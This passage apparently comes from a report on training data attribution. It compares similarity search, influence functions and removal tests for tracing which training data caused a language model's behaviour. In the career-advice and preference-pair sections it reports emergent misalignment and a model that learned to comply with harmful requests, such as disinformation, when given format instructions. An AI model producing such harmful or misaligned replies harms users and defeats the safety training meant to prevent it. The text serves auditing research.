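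In a larger test, the interpretability company Goodfire used OLMo 3's public data to predict how training on preferred and rejected replies would change the model. Ai2 (2026) reports that the method found changes nobody had thought to look for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

TAME scores tokens without being given a concept. Masud and Parvez used word lists only to interpret the results, and they checked whether words of certainty scored highly just because they were rare. Rarity did not explain the pattern in Llama, but it mostly did in Qwen. Masking worked in both models, so the scores were useful even where it was doubtful that certainty explained them. But a token scores highly whenever fine-tuning made it more likely, whether or not the reason was harmful. On a mixed dataset, an auditor would still have to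 work out which high-scoring words were related to the bleach answer.

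## Whether the most similar examples are the most influential

Estimating the influence of documents, groups or tokens takes access to the model's weights and a great deal of computation. Searching the training data for similar text takes much less computation, so an auditor will often receive a list ranked by similarity. An auditor who wants to treat that list as a list of causes can reasonably do so only to the extent that it agrees with a ranking by influence.

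### Similarity as one factor of influence

There is a mathematical reason to expect some agreement. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, work it out for a very simple classifier, which multiplies the numbers x that describe an input by one table of weights and turns the result into a probability for each label. Let r be the error on an example, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the right answer (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others). For two examples with gradients g and g′,

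$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\cdot\cos(x, x')$$

The first factor compares the model's errors on the two inputs, and the second is the ordinary similarity between the inputs. The plain dot product of the gradients splits in the same way, into (r·r′)(x·x′). The same split holds for the last layer of a deep network, with embeddings in place of the inputs, but the earlier layers add other terms.

Suppose the company's filter gives a new reply about bleach an 80 percent chance of being dangerous, and the correct label is "dangerous". The filter's error is (−0.2, 0.2). Here are three invented training replies, each with an embedding of length 1.

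| Training reply | Label | Similarity | Error | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase that the filter already gets right | Dangerous | 0.9 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.0036 |
| Loosely related tip that the filter still gets wrong | Dangerous | 0.5 | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.12 |
| Safety warning with much the same wording | Safe | 0.9 | (0.3, −0.3) | −0.108 |

The loosely related tip scores 33 times as high as the paraphrase, and the warning has a strong effect in the wrong direction. Similarity predicts influence well only among examples with the same label and similar errors.

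Hanawa and colleagues also put 14 similarity and gradient measures through three basic tests, on six small datasets of images, text and tables. The first checks whether a measure's ranking changes when an untrained network replaces the trained one, as it should if the ranking reflects what the model learned. The second checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label the model predicted for the input. For the third, they merged the labels into two arbitrary classes and checked whether the top example still came from the same original category as the input.

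| Measure | Ranking depends on the model | Same label | Same original category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | No | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

These results mildly favor nearest-example explanations. Last-layer embeddings reflect the model, and comparing them usually turns up a sensible example. But Hanawa and colleagues designed the two label tests to measure whether people would find an explanation plausible. A photo of a dog can affect how a network classifies a cat, so the influence function's score of 37 percent doesn't prove that it identified the wrong causes.

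### The same odd examples for every query

The influence function did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A relevant example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gives a dot product of 0.9. An irrelevant example whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 gives 1.0, so it ranks first. Hanawa and colleagues found that some training images with large gradients were selected repeatedly, regardless of the test image's class.

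*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) tested four influence methods on photos of dogs and fish and on text messages labeled as spam or not. The photos that appeared in the most explanations were usually class outliers, which are ambiguous or mislabeled examples with a high loss. With ordinary influence functions, two randomly chosen explanations of ten examples each shared, on average, 16 percent of the distinct examples across both.

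One of the four methods, relative influence, penalizes examples that affect the model as a whole. It cut the overlap to 6 percent, and the examples it listed looked more like the cases they were supposed to explain. To test whether the lists were also more accurate, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in the text messages, such as labeling every message in French as spam, and confirmed that the model had learned them. For a message covered by a rule, a good explanation should list training messages that the rule also covers. With ordinary influence functions, the rule covered 82 percent of the listed messages. With relative influence, it covered only 30 percent, because the messages from which the model learned an odd rule had a high loss and were therefore penalized.

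An auditor who sees the same strange document on every list therefore can't simply discard it. *AIDE* (2024), from the same group, explains that ambiguous and mislabeled examples strongly influence where a classifier draws the line between classes. Such examples may affect many outputs, but they do little to explain why a particular output differs from the others.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

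Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared similarity with influence on a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained a model with 8 billion weights on English C4, a web text collection of 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. They then searched the whole collection for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in.

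Their keyword search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They also ranked passages with Gecko, a general-purpose text embedding, and with TrackStar, their own gradient method, which applies a Hessian correction and divides each gradient by its length.

Each method was scored on how often its top ten passages included one that states the fact, and on how much those passages changed the model. The second score is the change in the probability of the right answer after training the finished model for one more step on a single passage, averaged over the top ten.

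| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Text embedding (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without its Hessian correction | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| The same, without dividing out lengths | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

Keyword search was far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages it found had less than half as much effect on the model as TrackStar's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the right answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar selected.

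Many of TrackStar's passages seem to have helped the model guess. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. It doesn't mention Shumye, but it could strengthen an association between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. Partial matches like this were more common for rarer facts. Other results were plainly noise, such as a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia that ranked first for a claim about the city where Cadillac was founded.

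Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed with scale. Across models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as the models grew and as training went on. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the relevant fact. Even for the largest model, many of the most influential passages did not state the fact, and that model is small by current standards.

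The test probably exaggerates the gap, because one more step on a passage the model has already learned changes little, however much the passage mattered the first time. TrackStar also uses the same final gradients that determine the extra step, which gives it an advantage over keyword search. However, the last row of the table suggests that the outliers were mostly noise here. Without dividing out lengths, the method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, and training on them hardly changed the answer.

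Keyword search may also do well partly because the test questions share names with their sources. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed this overlap by corrupting the answers consistently, and keyword search lost its usual lead over influence methods.

### How much the two rankings overlap

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to generate 100 prompts on varied topics. For each reply, they ranked 100,000 training documents twice, once by keyword similarity and once by the size of their estimated influence, whether positive or negative. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, the two top-100 lists shared an average of 11 documents. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of about 0.1.

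34 percent of the 100 most similar documents were among the 1,000 most influential, and 28 percent of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. Chance would give 1 percent in both cases. So a highly similar document is much more likely than a random one to be highly influential, but most of the top 100 documents on either list are missing from the top 1,000 of the other.

Agreement also varied widely around the average, from nearly complete for some prompts to none for others. For a question about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, and it ranked 9,772nd by influence. Schoenegger and Roth found similar variation when they compared lists of five by hand. Keyword and embedding lists could match on all five entries, while keyword and gradient lists could share only one.

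Some of the disagreement may come from poor influence estimates. When Anders and colleagues left out the Hessian, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11 percent to 1 percent. If better estimates continue to increase the overlap, the true figure could be higher than 11 percent, but nobody retrained the models to check.

Anders and colleagues propose using keyword search to make a shortlist and influence estimates to reorder it. This would save a lot of computation, since one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. But reordering can't recover a document that the keyword search missed. In the bleach example, the dialogue about quitting a job shares almost no words with the answer, so the keyword search would leave it off the shortlist.

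### Crowded neighborhoods

Similarity might predict what a model does well even if no single neighbor matters much. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, point out that research on attribution implicitly assumes that the examples responsible for a behavior are few compared with the whole training set. They drop that assumption and measure how crowded the training data is around a text. If q is the text's embedding and the n training texts have embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the density at q is

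$$\text{density}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_i, q)$$

where K is large when two embeddings are close and falls toward zero as they move apart.

They first tested this by changing the training data themselves. They took 1,000 questions from an exam used to test language models, added copies or paraphrases of them to a fine-tuning set, and trained Llama 2 7B on it. Both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them went up.

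They then split the pretraining data of Pythia 6.9B into about 3.5 billion short passages. For 10,000 passages picked at random, they compared the density of the data around each with the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Comparing each passage with all 3.5 billion others was impractical, so they calculated one density from its 1,000 nearest neighbors and another from 10,000 random passages. Passages with closer neighbors had clearly lower perplexity. With the random sample, the correlation was weak, noisy and in the opposite direction.

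The rest of the training data can still be useful, because density only measures distance, and a distant document can still teach a model grammar, arithmetic or politeness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a text fairly close to a random collection of others may not closely resemble any particular kind of text. A passage that jumps from a recipe to a train timetable to a football score might be an example, and would be hard to predict.

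The nearest-neighbor result doesn't establish a cause either. A software license has thousands of near copies and is also formulaic, so it could be easy to predict for both reasons. For exam questions outside the training data, the density of the nearest neighbors did not reliably predict the question's perplexity and was only slightly related to the correct answer's perplexity.

The neighbors also contribute very little to the full formula. If K averages 0.8 for the 1,000 nearest passages and 0.001 for all the others, the neighbors contribute only about 0.02 percent of the total density. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the random part was so much larger than the neighbors' part that they reported the two separately. The expected relationship appeared only when they set aside nearly all of the data.

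### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

In a small fine-tuning set, a document's topic can predict its influence very well. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 118 of these additions and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC, a method that works backward through every training step, to estimate how removing each document would change the model's loss on 80 queries about animal welfare.

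They repeated this with five random training orders. Each time, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits, although edits made up only half of the 236 documents. A random draw of ten documents would be all edits about once in 1,250 tries. For 90 queries about the same companies and people on other subjects, such as the number of stores, four to six of the top ten were edits, which is what chance would give.

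An auditor could easily have guessed that the documents about animal welfare were responsible, because the other half of the data was about unrelated subjects. Brazilek and colleagues also ran a harder comparison with TrackStar and an 8-billion-weight model, in which each edit was paired with another section of the same article. Edits made up 68 percent of the top five for animal welfare queries, against 52 percent for general ones. Nearly a third of the top places for the animal welfare queries went to sections on matters like company history, which presumably shared the company's name with the query.

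Topic also didn't determine how the edits ranked within the group. Their exact order changed with the training order, and the edits that repeatedly appeared in the top ten gave concrete details, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. The study measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user. The researchers, who disclose ties to animal welfare organizations, argue that the edits already affect much larger models, but they did not test this.

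### What a text match shows

The largest tracing system in public use relies entirely on matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that compares a reply from one of its OLMo models with all of that model's training data in about four and a half seconds. For the largest model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and can't be extended without losing the match. To choose the most distinctive stretches, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each one and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a 450-token reply, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, picking at random if there are more, and uses BM25 to rank all the retrieved documents.

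Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having caused the reply, or as evidence or citations for it, but they describe matching as a heuristic for finding examples likely to be influential. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

The intuition that the most similar examples are the most influential is sound for long, unusual stretches of text and weaker for short or ordinary ones. If the chatbot repeated a distinctive phrase from the forum post about grout, the tool would show ten of the forty reposts, chosen at random.

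Word matching can also miss a source when the text has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables and functions in computer code, then tested OLMoTrace on it. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a competing method because each new name interrupted the match, and the short pieces left over appeared in many documents.

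*DataDignity*, the Microsoft study of 3,537 invented articles, shows that the phrasing of a question strongly affects whether retrieval finds a true source. The best standard retrieval method put one in its top ten 55.7 percent of the time when Li and colleagues asked plainly, but 12.0 percent of the time when they asked indirectly.

Even these figures are higher than an auditor should expect, because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven methods separately for each model and each style of question, while an auditor would have to choose in advance. With the model Qwen3-8B, one embedding method that searched with both the question and the answer found the source for 43.1 percent of plain questions, but for only 16.6 percent of questions reworded by replacing many of their words. Searching with the answer alone found the source for 30.8 percent of the plain questions and 43.0 percent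 of the reworded ones.

Li and colleagues did better by training a ranking model to tell true sources from "anti-documents", near copies that lack the crucial fact. The model ranked a true source in the top ten for 77.2 percent of plain questions and 17.7 percent of indirect ones. To train it, they needed many answers with known sources, which an auditor of an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have. They caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

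### Where similarity can stand in for influence

For facts, similarity is a fair proxy for influence. A keyword search usually finds training documents that state the fact, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such documents have more influence in larger models. The search will miss documents that contributed to a guess without stating the fact, so it is more useful for finding documents that contain a wrong date than for explaining why the model made one up.

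Similarity should also work for narrow fine-tuning, as long as the behavior concerns the subject of the data. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on 200 documents and 20 are about cleaning products, those 20 are the obvious place to look for the source of a new claim about grout, but a less obvious place to look for the source of recklessness on every subject.

Reasoning is harder to trace by keyword search. Searching for the numbers in a slope problem would not turn up the JavaScript function that Ruis and colleagues found among the most influential documents.

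Text matching has a similar difficulty with judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral judgments of a 32-billion-weight OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent were in its explanation, and only about 1 percent were in the decision itself. A decision takes only a few words, so it could never have accounted for many matches. Text matching also can't explain such a short decision, because words like "acceptable" appear in countless documents, and a match with any of them would not show why the model chose that verdict.

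Similarity is the least reliable guide to influence when the output reflects style or disposition. Even for grammar, Dai and colleagues found that a model can learn a pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it. In the bleach example, an auditor can search the training data for "grout" or "vinegar", but would miss the 20,000 shop conversations because those customers were asking about sofas, phones and shoes. The conversations resemble the chatbot's answer in their willingness to approve.

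## What changes when the top-ranked examples are removed

In a removal test, researchers delete the listed training examples, retrain the model and check whether its behavior changes. This is the strongest check on any top-k list, whether examples are ranked by similarity or by estimated influence, because it measures the effect of the examples instead of estimating it. However, researchers can easily misread a result that shows no change.

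Suppose the chatbot's training data includes 1,000 conversations in which an assistant approves a risky plan, and any 50 of them are enough for the chatbot to pick up the habit. Removing one conversation leaves 999, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. Removing the top 100 leaves 900, and the chatbot behaves as before. The habit disappears only when fewer than 50 conversations remain, so the company would have to delete at least 951. An auditor who stopped at 100 might well conclude that the conversations had nothing to do with the habit.

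This is the problem of redundant causes on a larger scale, and a second test can reveal it. Deleting examples only shows whether the model needed them to learn the habit. To find out whether a small selection would be enough, the company can train a model with only 50 of the conversations and see whether the habit appears. Here, the top 100 conversations are more than enough to produce the habit, but the model would learn it without them.

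### Bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues ran both kinds of test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and, in separate experiments, on wrong advice about cars and education. They then estimated each example's influence on harmful answers to 44 test questions, which included how to put out a pan of burning oil and what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each set of deletions, they retrained the model 12 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

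The influence scores were compared with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a chatbot's replies are. The results below are for career advice, with 20 percent of the examples deleted.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| 20% most influential | About 40% |
| 20% least influential | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
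| 20% least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The result depended on which 20 percent of the examples were deleted, so the examples clearly contribute unequally, and the influence scores captured some of the difference. But deleting the 1,180 most influential examples removed only about a ninth of the misalignment. A top-10 list would have shown less than 1 percent of those 1,180.

Results from training on small selections help explain why. The model became only slightly misaligned when trained on 1 percent of the data (59 examples), but 5 percent (295 examples) made it about as misaligned as the full dataset did, even when Paulo and colleagues picked the examples at random. Deleting the top 20 percent leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as the 5 percent selection.

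The choice of examples still mattered. One selection of 5 percent of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, and another produced only 20 percent. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the data by influence, split it into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth and about 20 points lower for the least influential. The rate mostly fell from each part to the next less influential one, so the influence scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends.

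Training only on low-influence examples still made the model misaligned, though the very bottom of the ranking may be an exception. Paulo and colleagues also trained on small selections, repeating the examples until the model had taken as many training steps as usual. The bottom 1 percent barely increased misalignment, but the top 1 percent produced most of the full effect. This is the study's best evidence that influence is concentrated in a few examples. The top 1 percent was 59 short examples, which an auditor could read in an hour.

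The advice in the most influential examples is also more reckless than in the least influential ones. One of the most influential examples is advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Another is advice to a software developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA. One of the least influential is a recommendation that a business analyst with nine years' experience take a beginner's Excel course, which is poor advice but not reckless. Milder examples like this may have held the behavior back, which would explain why deleting them made the model worse.

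Nobody has found a description that fully explains the influence ranking. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference may be how well each example trains a model to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential 20 percent gave bad career advice just under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for the full dataset.

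WildGuard was at a disadvantage in these tests because the examples it had to rank were all bad, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with half bad and half good advice. Given a random pair of one bad and one good example, WildGuard rated the bad one as more harmful 99.98 percent of the time, while the influence scores ranked it higher only 91.71 percent of the time. Even so, deleting the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting those WildGuard rated most harmful. Deleting by influence score removed more good advice, but the bad advice it removed had apparently done more damage.

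The examples ranked as most influential also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the two influence rankings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. A ranking made for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both trained on the same examples.

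Training on just the 59 examples produced most of the effect, which suggests concentrated influence. But a random 295 examples worked as well as the whole dataset, and deleting 1,180 examples hardly reduced the behavior, which suggests diffuse influence. These results are compatible if nearly all the examples can produce the behavior and some produce it faster. The evidence for diffuse influence matters more to an auditor who wants to remove the behavior, because deleting a short list of examples would not have fixed this model.

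### Thirty thousand preference pairs

Every example in the career dataset was bad advice, so plenty of it remained after any deletion. Harmful examples are more likely to be a small fraction of an ordinary company's data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes such a case, which arose by accident in the open model OLMo 2 7B.

The problem appeared during preference training. Each training item consists of a prompt, an accepted reply and a rejected reply, and the model learns to make the accepted reply more likely. Before this stage, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward it still refused the original request, but it complied 95 percent of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". Other formatting instructions had a similar effect on other harmful requests.

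To trace the cause, Goodfire collected 150 harmful requests on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each request, it subtracted the embedding of the refusal from the embedding of the harmful reply, then averaged the differences into a single direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it also subtracted the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the accepted reply, and it ranked the pairs by how closely these differences pointed in that direction. The ranking measures similarity between changes in behavior instead of between topics.

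Most of the top-ranked pairs involved harmful requests with detailed style instructions, where the accepted reply complied and the rejected reply refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The researchers then changed the data in three ways, repeated the preference training each time, and tested the model on 120 requests that real users had sent to chatbots.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies |
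|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but switch the accepted and rejected replies | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were only about 8 percent of the data, but deleting them had a much larger effect than deleting 20 percent of the career advice, which lowered misalignment by about 11 percent in relative terms. This is probably because the remaining career advice was still all bad, while the remaining preference data was mostly about other things and included pairs that taught the model to refuse.

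Switching the replies removes 30,000 examples of complying and adds 30,000 examples of refusing. The added examples might have reduced the behavior whatever had caused it, so the figure for switched replies is not a cleaner measure of the same influence. The third result is also hard to interpret, because dropping four of the twenty language models that wrote the replies removed many pairs unrelated to harmful requests, and each ranking method picked a different set of four.

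An auditor could have guessed what was wrong from a top-10 list, because the five highest-ranked pairs all show the same pattern. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted replies by grading several candidates, and it may have given higher grades to replies that followed the user's instructions, even when those instructions were part of a harmful request. But the auditor couldn't have learned from the ten pairs that fixing the problem would take tens of thousands of deletions, or that more than a third of the behavior would remain afterward.

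The best ranking method also depended on the number of deletions. Goodfire compared its embedding method with a gradient method and with a language model that graded each reply for toxicity. Both did better than the embedding method at the smallest number of deletions tested, but the embedding method did best at 30,000. It cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

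*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that removing the top-ranked examples works less reliably for traits that one model passes to another through seemingly unrelated data.

### Why scores don't add up

To predict a group's effect without retraining, researchers usually add up its members' influence scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this method on simple classifiers. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, and retrained without each group.

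The sums ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually underestimated how much the model would change, sometimes by a lot. The influence formula assumes that the remaining data constrains the weights as strongly as the full training set did, but the deleted examples provided some of that constraint.

In a simple case, eight near-identical examples all push one weight in the same direction, each with a gradient of 0.5. The loss has a total curvature of 10 along that weight, with 1 from each of the eight examples and 2 from the rest of the data. The influence formula predicts that deleting one example will move the weight by 0.5/10 = 0.05. Accounting for the lost curvature gives 0.5/9, or about 0.056, so the error is small. For deleting all eight, the formula predicts 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. But that deletion leaves a curvature of only 2, so the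 weight moves by about 4/2 = 2, five times as far as predicted.

In general, if g is the sum of the deleted group's gradients, H is the Hessian for all the data and H_W is the part that the group contributes, the two estimates of how far the weights move are

$$\text{sum of the scores: } H^{-1}g \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } (H-H_W)^{-1}g$$

Koh and colleagues found the corrected version surprisingly accurate, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. They also constructed cases in which the simple sum does not underestimate the effect, so an auditor can't treat it as a guaranteed minimum. Unlike large neural networks, their classifiers have a single best setting of the weights.

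Ranking examples one at a time can also pick the wrong group. Suppose two interchangeable documents together add 5 to an answer's log-probability, and two unrelated documents add 1 each. Removing just one of the interchangeable documents changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, and a top-2 list shows the unrelated pair, whose total is only 2. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that choosing examples by their individual influence can miss the most influential group even in linear regression. Recalculating the scores after each deletion partly solves the problem, but it wouldn't help in this example because neither interchangeable document looks influential until the other is gone.

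The same weakness appears when researchers use scores to decide which examples to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), small networks trained on the images with the best individual scores did worse on new images than networks trained on randomly selected ones. The high-scoring images were too similar, so each one added little to the others.

### How many deletions flip a prediction

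Another approach is to count how many examples must be deleted before the output changes. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) does this for simple classifiers that sort texts into two categories. Its algorithm ranks the training texts by their estimated influence on a prediction and adds up the scores until the total is large enough to flip that prediction. It then updates the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the first set.

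With a classifier based on word counts, the algorithm found a set of training reviews whose removal was expected to flip the prediction for 78 percent of the movie reviews tested. These sets contained 151 reviews on average, and retraining without them nearly always confirmed the flip. For student essays, the algorithm found such a set only 12 percent of the time.

In one case, the classifier labeled a favorable review as negative, but would have labeled it positive if one training review had been removed. That training review was unfavorable and, like the test review, mentioned sex and drugs, but the two had little else in common. Someone contesting the label could reasonably argue that the match was superficial. Yang and colleagues note that in other cases, removing any one of several different sets of training examples might flip the same prediction, so finding one set doesn't prove that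 it was uniquely responsible.

Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, counted deletions for neural networks that classify small photos. They avoided gradients altogether. They trained as many as 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training photos, and recorded how confidently each network classified a given test photo. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts this confidence from the list of photos in the network's training set S:

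$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The weight θᵢ is the amount that training photo i adds to the prediction, or subtracts from it if θᵢ is negative. To find a small set whose removal causes a mistake, the researchers delete the photos with the largest weights and retrain the model to check.

One study tested 300 photos from CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photos in ten classes. For about half of the test photos, deleting 250 or fewer training photos was enough to make networks misclassify them on average. For a fifth, fewer than 40 deletions were enough. Retraining confirmed these estimates in more than 90 percent of cases, though the minimum number of deletions needed could be lower.

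These numbers fall between the first two views. Deleting 250 photos removes only half a percent of the training set, so influence on these predictions is far from evenly spread, but 250 is still 25 times as many examples as a top-10 list shows. The classifier also has only ten possible answers, and a small change can flip an uncertain prediction. No one knows how many deletions it would take to change a chatbot's advice.

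Ilyas and colleagues also tried choosing the deletions by influence functions, TracIn and embedding distance. The best of these methods required more than 600 deletions to make networks misclassify a fifth of the test photos, compared with 40 for the researchers' own weights. A poor ranking can therefore make influence look much more diffuse than it is. If the company deletes the top 500 documents on its list and the model still gives the bleach answer, the cause may be thousands of other documents or just 40 that the ranking missed.

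Unlike the scores in the previous section, these weights could be summed to predict accurately the effect of removing a group of photos. Across deletions of 10 to 1,280 photos, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. One likely reason is that each network trained on only half the photos, so a photo's closest substitutes were often missing and its own effect could be detected.

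Even this wouldn't reveal the 1,000 risky conversations from the start of this section. A random half of the data would contain about 500 of them, ten times as many as the model needs, so each would still get a weight of about zero. One conversation more or less would make a difference only if the company trained on random samples of about 5 percent, which would contain around 50 of the risky conversations. Ilyas and colleagues suspect that smaller samples reveal the effects of larger groups. When they used samples of 10 percent instead of 50, the top-ranked photos sometimes changed.

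### Chance differences between training runs

A removal test compares separate training runs, so some of the difference it finds comes from random factors such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how large this share is. They removed each image in turn from two tiny training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 small photos. For each removal, they compared 50 versions of the network trained with the image to 50 trained without it. They calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

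When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photos, so chance could easily account for the difference for most pairs of training and test images. When the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the data varied, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.487 for the photos. More complex networks had higher p-values. A few pairs showed a consistent effect in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for pairs like these.

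They also found that a stable score can be misleading. The cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while the effect it was supposed to estimate had one of 0.331. The method may therefore produce the same list after every training run even though the real effect varies, which could falsely reassure an auditor.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the noise more optimistically. They think attribution methods can predict the effect of leaving out one example reasonably well, but that the effect is so small compared with random variation that researchers need many training runs to see it.

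A rough calculation shows how many. If the runs vary with a standard deviation of σ and the removal changes the result by Δ, the difference will be twice its standard error when the number of runs in each condition is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If the influences of the invented grout posts and shop conversations behind the bleach answer are additive, and the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the company would need this many runs with the documents and the same number without them.

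| Documents removed | Change in log-probability | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| One shop conversation | 0.0002 | 50,000,000 |
| One grout post | 0.05 | 800 |
| All ten grout posts | 0.5 | 8 |
| All 20,000 shop conversations | 4.0 | 1 |

A company could run the removal test on all the shop conversations together, but not on any single one. The test is therefore much better suited to groups of examples than to the individual entries on a top-k list.

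Researchers can reduce the noise by giving the runs they compare the same starting weights and the same order of data. *LoRIF* (2026) did this with a small language model trained on 1,024 short texts, with and without each of 50 texts. It still repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

Noise in retraining can also make a good attribution method look bad. Researchers often grade a method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the results with the method's predictions. If λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and each result is an average over R runs, then

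$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

With λ = 3 and one run per subset, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear to be only 0.4. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes repeating some of the runs to estimate the noise and then correcting for it, which takes less computation than averaging it out.

Averaging across retrained models can hide a document's influence. Suppose every retrained version of the chatbot recommends mixing bleach and vinegar to 1 percent of users who ask. When one document is removed, nine retrained models out of ten never give the answer, and the tenth gives it to 10 percent of users. The average is still 1 percent, so the document appears to have no influence. But an auditor who retrained the model once without it would probably see the answer disappear and conclude that the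 document was the cause. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small curve-fitting experiment. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

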